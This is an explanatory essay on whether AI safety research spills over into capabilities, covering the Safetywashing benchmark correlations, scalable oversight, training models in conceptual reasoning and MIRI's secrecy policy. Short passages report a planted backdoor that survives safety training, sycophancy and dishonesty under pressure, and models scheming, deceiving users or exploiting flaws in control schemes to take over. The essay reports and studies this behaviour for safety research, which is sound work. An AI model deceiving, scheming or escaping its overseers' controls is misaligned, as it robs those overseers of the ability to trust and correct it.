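1. Run many models on standard capability benchmarks, and rescale the results so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

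Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component captured 71 percent of the variation in the models' scores, so a single number describes their general ability fairly well.

The scores in this example are invented. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Higher scores in the last two columns mean a safer model.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
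|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.06 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.50 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.35 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 0.85 | 45 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.06 | 60 | 50 |

With only two capability tests that tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Each capability score is therefore the sum of the model's two rescaled results, divided by √2. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then:

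correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, the sum is 24 and the correlation is −0.2. By this method, the truthfulness test would count as mostly measuring capability, and the jailbreak test as measuring something else.

### What correlated with capability

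About half of the real safety benchmarks had high correlations. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models, again with higher scores meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
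| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
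| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

A strong negative correlation, unlike a weak one, means that a safety benchmark closely tracks capability. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and correct answers lower a model's safety score. Its scores therefore track capability about as closely as QuALITY's do, but they fall as models improve, which means that the danger grows.

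Ren and colleagues think these results show that arguing about whether a topic is "really" safety teaches us little. Hendrycks had led the work on ETHICS, which turned out to be one of the benchmarks that track capability most closely. He had also recommended calibration as a safety goal separate from accuracy, but whether it tracks capability depends on how it is measured. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error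 alone.

### The advice to funders

Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with general capability. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow, and to leave the rest to capabilities researchers. They also warn that grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work, because that description appeals to grantmakers. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, adds that safety researchers may have little computing power if AI begins to automate AI research, and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

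The argument from safety benchmarks that track general capability is mainly about redundancy. If bigger models will be more truthful anyway, a truthfulness project may add little, whether or not it also advances capabilities. The correlation of 0.81 between capability and TruthfulQA scores means that more capable models usually score higher, but it doesn't follow that a project which raises the score makes models more capable.

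Suppose a project teaches model C in the invented example to admit when it is unsure, which raises its truthfulness score from 50 to 58 but does not change its knowledge or mathematics scores. The project has no measurable spillover, even though the truthfulness benchmark has a 0.9 correlation with capability. Another project might use a new training method that makes model E much harder to jailbreak and also improves its mathematics. That project has spillover, even though jailbreak resistance barely correlates with capability.

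Telling these projects apart requires training the same model with and without the new method and testing both versions, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022. A funder could pay for a small pilot first, or make the comparison a condition of the grant. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early research on making image classifiers robust used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

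Even a careful comparison would miss commercial effects and any ideas that another group picks up later, as happened with induction heads. *Safetywashing* has no figure for interpretability, which lacked well-established benchmarks.

### Why correlations change

One reader of the post pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training. A benchmark could therefore correlate highly with capability because safety research worked. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks.

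The researchers hope that safety work will raise some of these correlations, ideally by finding a way to train models that improves as many safety properties as possible along with capability. A high correlation could therefore mean either that a problem never needed safety researchers or that they have already largely solved it. A funder who looks only at the correlation might stop paying for the research that raised it.

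The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability depends heavily on which models are tested. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* were different sizes of a single model, Qwen1.5. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how a small group of models can mislead. They measured how often models recognised harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20 models.

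A trend can also reverse between model generations. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, but predicted that this might change. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports such a change in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model had a sycophancy score of 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro models scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. The new gap is small and the cause of the reversal is unknown, but sycophancy did not always grow with capability in this family.

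### Larger studies

The largest follow-up partly supports the 2024 findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to rankings on other tests of the same property. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. The main results held for models from both before and after October 2024.

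But Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by another model, was a better predictor of how well two benchmarks agreed than being meant to measure the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, for example, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 0.81 when models pick from a list. When models write their own answers, the correlation is 0.33 for truthfulness alone and 0.73 for answers that are both truthful and informative. A funder could therefore reach opposite conclusions about truthfulness research from the same questions, depending on how the answers are scored.

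Safety may also not be a single quantity that can be correlated with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found that one underlying factor explained only 47 percent of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77 percent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A project can therefore raise a model's refusal score, with no sign of a gain in general capability, by making the model less useful and hardly any safer.

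### Correlated problems that still need work

Sometimes a safety score rises with capability while the part that matters for safety stays almost the same. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions, and found that:

safety rate ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

Suppose a small model produces workable plans 40 percent of the time and a large one 90 percent, and both have a safety awareness of 50 percent. The safety rate rises from 20 to 45 percent even though safety awareness is the same. In the real open-source models, planning also improved with size, while safety awareness stayed between 38 and 57 percent. Someone who saw only the safety rate might conclude that bigger models would solve the problem.

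A better benchmark can measure honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models say things they don't believe when somebody pressures them. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This supports Hendrycks's earlier advice to separate the two. A grant for "truthfulness" could fund work on accuracy, which companies will improve anyway, or on honesty, which tends to get worse as they build larger models.

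More recent models show the same kind of gap. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models' answers for harm and for qualities such as comprehension and tone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks a more useful question for a funder, which is how much work it takes to fix a problem as models grow. The proposed law is:

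effort = a × N^α

The effort needed to correct a problem is modeled as aN^α, where N is capability, measured by a proxy such as model size, and a and α differ for each problem. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than N. In tests on Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes, so a tenfold increase in N barely changes the effort for the first and triples it for the second. For sycophancy, α was estimated at 0.89, which would mean nearly eight times the effort, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the effort grows more slowly than N.

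Canale also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the model sees a certain trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but when they didn't, it survived safety training in four of the five models. The hard part was finding the problem, and a funder can't tell how hard that will be from a benchmark's correlation with capability.

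### Defining alignment research

If benchmarks can't sort projects reliably, a funder might try to define alignment research and fund only that. In a discussion of possible definitions, one participant suggested counting research as alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to make AI systems aligned, since people usually say what their goals are.

Richard Ngo objected that under this definition, someone could read all of Chris Olah's work on interpretability and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. A team that built a leading model to study its safety would count as alignment researchers, however much it advanced capabilities. Ngo also feared that grants would go to people who had learned to say the right things. The other participant replied that grantmakers should judge whether a proposal is useful for alignment, whatever the applicant's motives. This is sensible,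 but it doesn't solve the funder's original problem.

Ngo's own definition relies on how researchers work. He thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research, because important discoveries tend to have effects in many areas and researchers disagree about which effects are good. He would look for two features:

- a focus on a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, rather than its average performance
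- an attempt to understand a model's thinking scientifically, rather than just get better results.

Research with both features is at the alignment end of his spectrum, and research with neither is at the capabilities end. He puts most machine learning research in a separate category because it improves narrow applications.

A grantmaker can usually look for both features in a proposal, which is an advantage over predicting its effects. But the features don't show whether the research will also advance capabilities. The work on induction heads was a scientific study of what happens inside a model, yet it helped other people design H3. Ngo offers his definition as a guide to what will help with alignment, and he expects the best research to be useful for other things too.

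Others propose judging research by its effects instead of labeling it. TW123, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests two conditions: the research might reduce the risk of extinction from AI, after allowing for any harm from shorter timelines, and companies, governments and others don't already have enough reason to do it. Another writer would list each project's effects on separate risks, such as misaligned AI, misuse and arms races, because a project can reduce one and increase another. Listing the effects shows where two people who disagree about a grant differ, but it doesn't make the effects easier to predict.

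### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily check. Examples include debate and iterated amplification, which OpenAI's early alignment researchers hoped to build on top of RLHF. Researchers usually pursue scalable oversight for the sake of alignment, so it counts as alignment research if the test is what researchers aim to do. By Ngo's definition, whether it counts depends on the project, since one team might look for rare sabotage while another tries to raise average accuracy.

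Ren and colleagues class scalable oversight as close to capabilities research because scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets common in oversight experiments, correlate with general capability at 0.78 and 0.89. They argue that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting more questions right, and note that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for process supervision, the step-by-step feedback that improves models' performance in mathematics.

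The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they are based on how well a model answers the questions by itself. An oversight experiment measures whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help from a model that may be wrong or dishonest. Suppose a judge gets 50 percent of the questions right alone and 65 percent after watching two models debate, while each model gets 80 percent alone. Oversight adds 15 points to the judge's score, and the models' own score of 80 doesn't measure that gain. A stronger model might score 90 but argue so persuasively for its mistakes that the judge falls to 60. Canale cites research in which oversight became less successful as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model widened. If that holds generally, scalable oversight is the kind of problem that Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to work on.

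The concern about spillover is still reasonable. A company that can grade difficult work reliably can also train models to do it. Ngo expects scalable oversight to be more useful for capabilities than theoretical research on how agency works. One writer who wanted to list separate risks used scalable oversight as an example. Better feedback makes an AI less likely to learn unintended goals, but it also makes AI easier to sell and shortens timelines, which could bring misuse, arms races or deceptive models sooner.

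Funders should weigh these effects separately for each project. A study of whether judges notice sabotage that researchers have planted in code is mostly useful to people who distrust the model. A cheaper way to grade long business reports is useful to every company that sells an AI assistant, and those companies have good reason to pay for it themselves. Researchers could accurately describe both projects as scalable oversight and report both sets of results on the same benchmark.

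## Training AI systems to be better at alignment research

Debate and other oversight methods help people check an AI system's work. In 2026 several safety researchers argued for also improving the skills AI needs to do alignment research itself, especially reasoning about philosophy, strategy and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer. Such projects aim to make AI more capable, so the spillover is any gain that carries over to other skills, above all those companies use to build stronger AI.

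### Why some safety researchers want it

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect that people will eventually be too slow to check most of what AI systems do. People will then have to let the systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing other dangers and choosing a strategy, which Greenblatt and Stastny call deference. They think deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and would much rather have more time, but a company that can't get it may have no better option.

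If developers have to defer to an AI on alignment research, Greenblatt and Stastny would choose the weakest one that can do the job. A more capable AI is harder to supervise and, they think, more likely to scheme, which means to hide its own aims while behaving well in tests. But an AI can't do the job until it has every necessary skill, and some may develop late. It might be able to run experiments long before it can tell a promising approach to alignment from a plausible dead end. A company would then have to keep building stronger and more dangerous models until that judgement appeared. Training the judgement directly would let the company stop sooner.

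They would like to do this without making other dangers arrive sooner, but concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They are much less keen on making models more useful in general, which would clearly speed up AI progress. They think that could make sense only late in the process, if there were no other way to get a missing skill.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that the AI doesn't have to be wiser than people, and that judgement comparable to that of Rohin Shah or Nate Soares would probably be enough, even though Shah and Soares disagree about a great deal. They worry that companies have little reason to train even that much. Customers reward work they can check quickly, and good judgement on questions without clear feedback is hard to sell. A model with good judgement might also tell employees that their company is behaving recklessly, and the company may prefer to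 train it not to.

Wei Dai, an independent writer on philosophy and AI, previously wanted AI to become better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could help align the next generation. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he proposed making AI more strategically competent, which may be easier. Such an AI might realise that letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves is too dangerous, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai prefers this to AI systems refusing on their own to work on self-improvement, because a company could treat the refusal as a fault and train it away.

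He himself raised the main danger, which is that a misaligned AI could use better strategic skill to take over. One reader thought strategic skill would mostly rise with general capability anyway. Another pointed out that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate everyone else.

### The Redwood project

A team at Redwood Research, working with Anthropic, has started on a version of this. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen first raised money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, to study acausal interactions. These are situations in which agents that can't communicate each choose by reasoning about what the other will do. The team wanted AI assistants for this research, so it began measuring and improving AI systems' conceptual reasoning, which it also expected to be "differentially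 useful" for other safety work.

Thomas Larsen, who supported them through Manifund, admired the team but thought progress on acausal interactions might be harmful. He added that Good Ventures didn't fund this type of work, though Open Philanthropy could still recommend it to other donors. He gave no reason for Good Ventures' position, so his comments aren't evidence that anyone refused the project over capabilities spillover.

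In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description for the research training programme MATS, Oesterheld acknowledges that companies already train many of the skills AI needs for important advisory work, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, and that these skills also cause AI risk. His team looks for useful skills that ordinary training neglects or makes worse, for example by teaching a model to flatter its users.

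Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests into one score:

- LMCA, which counts for 60 percent, asks a model to rate arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. It contains 1,461 arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings match those of expert researchers.
- ACCoRD, which counts for 20 percent, checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. A model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
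- DTBench, which counts for the other 20 percent, has 407 questions about decisions in which a model faces an accurate prediction of its own behaviour, or deals with near copies of itself.

Expert ratings vary, so the team estimates that an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest achievable score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

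LMCA scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach its limit in about a year. If so, models are already gaining much of this skill through ordinary progress, and an outside project would mainly make it arrive some months earlier. But LMCA only measures how well models judge other people's arguments. Producing a good new argument is probably harder, and the team hopes to add a measure of that later.

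### Shared weaknesses and techniques that spread

One critic of these proposals argued in a public essay that current models are bad at alignment research for many of the same reasons they are bad at AI research. They weigh evidence poorly, get lost in messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these weaknesses would also help a company that wanted its models to invent a better architecture.

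Training AI systems in a narrower skill might still advance AI capabilities more broadly. Even if a method made a model better only at philosophy, a company could see that it worked and apply it to other subjects. The prompt "Let's think step by step" seemed like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it was an early step toward reasoning models.

A researcher who had helped build a decision theory dataset defended the work in reply. The researcher accepted that techniques generalise by default, but thought much of the useful work didn't involve new techniques, such as recording philosophers' discussions for training data or writing good grading instructions for philosophical essays. The researcher also thought new general-purpose training methods were a poor choice for safety researchers, because companies would probably find them first.

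The defender also expected some techniques to help philosophy more than AI research. When a program can check a model's answers, companies can train on the results directly. Training on another model's opinion of the answers is usually worse, so improving that method matters most in subjects where no such check exists. This is plausible, but programs can't check incident reports, business plans or research proposals either. Companies would like to grade those too, and a grading method that worked on moral philosophy might well work on them.

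### Whether the work can be both easy and harmless

The critic thought that defenders of these projects make two claims that are hard to believe together if conceptual reasoning overlaps with general AI capabilities. They are confident that a small team can make models much better at conceptual reasoning, because companies have neglected it. When asked about spillover, they reply that speeding up AI is very difficult, because companies have already spent billions of dollars on it and found all the easy improvements.

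The defender answered with an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A fluent speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at ethics, because the model already knows how to debate ethics in English. Something similar seemed to happen with decision theory. While building the dataset, the defender's team sometimes saw older Claude models reason that an action was better "because 0>1", a kind of mistake the defender didn't remember them making elsewhere. Such a model may need only a few examples to start applying arithmetic it already knows to decision theory.

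A simple model with invented numbers shows when the defender is right. Suppose skill at philosophy is the sum of general reasoning, which AI research also uses, and habits specific to philosophy, each scored out of 50. Companies have raised general reasoning to 45 but left the philosophical habits at 15. A new dataset adds 20 points to the habits and half a point to general reasoning. The philosophy score rises from 60 to 80.5 while AI research gains only the half point, so there is very little spillover even though the work is easy and the skills overlap.

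If models are bad at philosophy because they can't tell good ideas from bad ones when nobody can check them, they lack a general reasoning ability, and a dataset that taught it would also help with AI research. The contradiction is therefore a problem only for people who promise that general ability, and some of the proposals come close to promising it. Greenblatt and Stastny want better research in messy conceptual areas and better judgement wherever feedback is poor. The critic was less worried about a model that reasons well about safety strategy than about one that reasons well about any question without a known answer, because the second might work out how to build models that keep learning after training.

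### What anyone has measured

The critic offered to reconsider if shown examples of a narrow skill improving with no general mechanism behind it. There is little evidence so far. The critic mentioned cases in which training on logic problems had improved models at unrelated mathematics. The defender had heard the opposite from capabilities researchers, who said that training on one type of task usually doesn't generalise far at smaller scales, and that a philosophy dataset would help little because it would be too distant from what customers want. The defender counted instruction-following and longer reasoning as exceptions, though longer reasoning slightly lowered a model's score on everyday knowledge in experiments by Kojima and colleagues.

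Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics and code to open-ended thinking, has been studied more. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* reviews signs that training on checkable answers harms open-ended thinking. In some experiments, models with this training did better than the models they started from when each gave one answer, but worse when each could make many attempts, possibly because the training had narrowed the range of ideas they tried. Other groups dispute that result. OpenAI's o3 also made up answers to factual questions about people 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for o1. One explanation is that the grading rewarded lucky guesses and gave no credit for "I don't know".

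If this is right, companies' progress in mathematics and code won't automatically make models good at philosophy, which strengthens the case for training that skill separately. But o3 and o1 may differ in other ways that affect how often they guess, and the essay's author knew of no test that had compared a model's conceptual work at different stages of its training.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides weak evidence that conceptual reasoning can differ from general capability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest model on many other tests, but Cooper and colleagues found that it scored below Opus 5 on their index. Scores on the index have also risen steadily as companies released more capable models. Conceptual reasoning could follow general capability over several years and still differ between two models of similar strength.

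None of this shows how much training a model on philosophy improves it at AI research, which is a funder's main question. The with-and-without comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could measure this if both versions of the model then attempted AI research tasks. Running it on a small model would cost little, though transfer may be broader in large models.

Companies train AI research skills directly, because those skills are commercially valuable and training tasks for them are fairly easy to build. Greenblatt and Stastny think models could become so specialised in AI research that they do key safety work poorly until they are extremely capable.

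As the defender argued, a few outsiders would add little if companies are already pushing this hard on the skills that matter most for timelines. But once AI does a large share of a company's research, even a small improvement in the AI's research judgement affects everything it works on.

### Weighing a small spillover against a large benefit

The defender's main complaint was that the critic had listed the downsides of this work without comparing them with its benefits. Almost all alignment research has some unwanted side effect, the defender argued, but turning a project down means losing whatever it would have achieved. The defender held that the spillover from this work is small because companies already train general skills so hard, and that the lost benefit would be large because hardly anyone is training the skills that safety work needs.

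The earlier break-even example, in which the field does 1,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, can show how much acceleration might count as "small". Suppose a project makes AI good enough to do conceptual safety work a month sooner, and that the AI then does as much useful work as the whole human field. The extra month adds about 83 researcher-years. With people and AI both working, each day sooner that powerful AI arrives removes 2,000 ÷ 365, or about 5.5, researcher-years. The project is worth funding unless it brings powerful AI forward by more than 15 days.

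That is a generous margin, but the estimate of 26 minutes is for an ordinary safety project, which isn't trying to make models reason better, so it can't be used to predict how much of the margin this work would use up.

The critic's other two objections both make the margin smaller. One is that some plans need time and gain little from better AI. Advocates for a pause have to persuade politicians, and engineers have to develop ways to verify how countries use their computing power. The critic doubted that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for people working with the US Congress to pass a bill. If all useful preparation is worth ten times as much as the safety research, as in an earlier variation, the break-even point falls from 15 days to a day and a half.

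One commenter replied that making AI better at safety research also provides more AI labour for safety before it is too late. The critic agreed that this could make up for much of the lost time, but only for work that AI can do. The critic also expected companies to have the best models and to use them to argue against a pause. The defender suggested training models to assess *whether* a pause is needed, which should help whichever side is right.

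The critic's remaining objection is that people may be unable to hand over alignment research because they can't trust the models, even if the models are skilled enough. Models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and nobody knows how to rule out worse. The critic thought conceptual skill would probably come with more capable models, but trustworthiness might not. If there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone can trust AI with the work, the extra month in the example is worth about 8 researcher-years, a lost day removes about 3, and the break-even point is just under three days. With both changes, it is less than seven hours.

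The defender replied that current models are aligned well enough for extra skill to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. That is a good answer for research that people can still check, but a weaker one for deferring to AI on work they can't check. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set scheming aside as a separate problem. They guess that AI has a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month's lead, but only after a good start, which includes AI that isn't scheming.

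Leaving this work unfunded also has risks. Models are becoming more persuasive, and *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* repeats Dai's worry that AI that is persuasive but bad at philosophy could derail people's own thinking. Millions of confident but mediocre answers might do more damage than the next model arriving slightly earlier.

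Much also depends on what companies do with the improvement. A responsible company could train a smaller model to the same level of conceptual skill, with a lower risk that the model schemes. But a company that keeps training until a fixed date, whatever its models can do, would end up with a model that is just as large and better at planning. And if people keep checking every result, a more thoughtful AI won't speed up the research much, because it will be limited by how fast they can check.

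### Dangerous skills that nobody is training

The defender worried most about spillovers into skills that would help an AI take over and that companies have little reason to teach. One such skill is finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards that people use to get work out of an AI they don't trust. Because these skills are neglected, a few researchers with a good dataset could make a real difference, and a misaligned model could use what they taught it. The defender worried less about general capabilities, because companies are already trying so hard to improve them that outsiders can hardly change how fast they grow.

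Conceptual reasoning attracts safety researchers because it is neglected, but the same neglect makes some related skills dangerous to train. Strategic competence seems the riskiest of the proposed targets, since planning to slow down the AI industry and planning to escape its control both require predicting how companies and governments will react. Judging arguments about ethics seems safer, but one commenter feared that a more reflective model would be more likely to think about its own goals and discover that they conflict with those of its makers.

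The critic wasn't confident that this research would do more harm than good, but called it a bad bet because other work, such as stopping models from recognising when they are being tested, looked just as promising and less risky. The defender replied that the alternatives have their own difficulties and risks. For teams that go ahead anyway, the critic recommended inviting outsiders to attack the plan, in public if the idea itself isn't dangerous, and deciding before the first experiment how to handle a dangerous result.

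## Research withheld for fear of spillover, and what it cost

In the cases of H3 and o1, safety researchers published work that other people may have used. Withheld research is harder to study because it has no outside readers or citations. The best-known example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results private.

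### MIRI's reasons for secrecy

Nate Soares (2018) explained MIRI's decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI was aiming for what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused him when he was ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He hoped MIRI could do the same for concepts that alignment depends on, such as optimisation.

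In one of the new projects, MIRI looked for a different foundation for AI. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the network's score, and the resulting network is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose workings people could follow from the start. MIRI says this engineering-heavy research was its main focus from 2017 to 2020.

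Under the new rule, MIRI kept a result private unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which results would help capabilities, and he cited two older discoveries as examples.

Soares favoured delaying publication of MIRI's discoveries, possibly for a very long time, because a good theory of alignment might turn out to be like either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and it could take five or ten years to find out which. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If one quantity is between 2 and 3 and another is between 4 and 5, their product is between 8 and 15. The method shows how large an error could be, but it doesn't make calculations any faster, and Soares thought MIRI should share discoveries like this as widely as possible.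 Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

Soares also had reasons for secrecy unrelated to what other people might do with the results. MIRI's ideas were still too rough to help most researchers, and explaining them took time away from developing better ones. Secrecy also seemed to help people think. Some MIRI researchers had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They reported brainstorming more freely in closed rooms, knowing that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. Soares thought that researchers who considered only ideas that were safe to publish would miss many of the deep ones.

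In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo praises MIRI for the sacrifice it made by withholding research because of capabilities externalities. Fear of spillover was only one of its reasons, and MIRI might have published much less in those years even without that concern.

### What became of the research

Soares expected MIRI's policy of withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting researchers and judging how good they were. Donors would see less of what they were paying for, and people outside MIRI would have less to build on and would offer less criticism. He still expected the policy to speed up the research overall, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

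Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether it failed because they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also said they had been moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. He didn't list secrecy among the possible causes.

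Some of the drawbacks he had predicted turned out to be modest. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors, and it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. In late 2017 it had hoped to hire around ten researchers within two years, and its research team grew by eight. The loss of outside criticism is harder to assess. A critic might have found a fatal flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years of work, or might have misunderstood the research and wasted everyone's time.

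The benefit of secrecy was probably small too. Soares had pointed out that if deep learning was already close to producing powerful AI, MIRI's results were unlikely to affect capabilities much. Today's leading models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so companies would probably have had little use for an unfinished alternative. But that was much less clear in 2018, when MIRI's own staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want a policy that would be safe only if powerful AI was near. A project that fails at alignment can also still contain an idea useful for something else.

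MIRI had already had one false alarm over logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Before releasing the theory, MIRI checked whether it was dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, called the check paranoid because the theory had no practical engineering in it. Soares observed in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using it.

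### A later project at MIRI

Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, thought his team there had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). He said so in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023), a written conversation with Bird Concept, Raemon and several of his teammates. He was describing a project in which a few junior researchers, loosely mentored by Soares, tried to work out how an AI's abilities might outrun its alignment. The project was separate from the work under the 2018 policy and much smaller, though people sometimes quote his remark as a verdict on that policy.

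The team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. The two were hard to tell apart, because the project aimed to learn how Soares thought and almost any idea might owe something to him. Before telling an outsider about an idea, the team would have needed a long conversation about where each part of it came from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

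As Kwa described it, the fear behind these rules depended on several things happening in turn:

1. Soares and Yudkowsky have a way of thinking that is useful for capabilities as well as alignment.
2. If the team talks about its work, other alignment researchers pick up this way of thinking.
3. It spreads from them to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI uses it to make faster progress.

If each step had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 6 percent chance. That might still justify caution if the harm were large enough. Kwa objected that the team didn't have enough evidence to believe the story, and so should have shared more.

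Kwa could identify one definite harm from withholding the research. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Shlegeris pointed out many problems, and Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from other computer scientists' ideas to lead to easy discoveries.

Kwa also suggested a less restrictive rule. Since a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, the team could have worked openly until it began to get impressive results and then become secretive. This would work well for a project that progresses in visible steps, but less well for the kind of insight Soares had worried about in 2018, whose uses might only become clear years after publication.

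Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, found the security rules "basically reasonable". He said he had learned more there than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa blamed secrecy, the team's inexperience and its trouble communicating with Soares, among other things. Soares added that he had been reluctant to mentor the team and had agreed to give it only limited time.

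Kwa thought that because the team was stuck, its secrets probably weren't very dangerous. That is reasonable for the ideas the team had, but the team's being stuck is weaker evidence about the ideas Soares kept from it because they were close to capabilities insights.

### Ideas about scratchpads and agents

In the comments on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit described a similar decision by his group, Alignment of Complex Systems, in Prague. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad to work things out on, as people do on paper. They also talked about harnesses (agent scaffolding), and thought they had a broadly correct explanation of why models were bad agents and how to improve them. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on studying the theory of agents made up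 of other agents.

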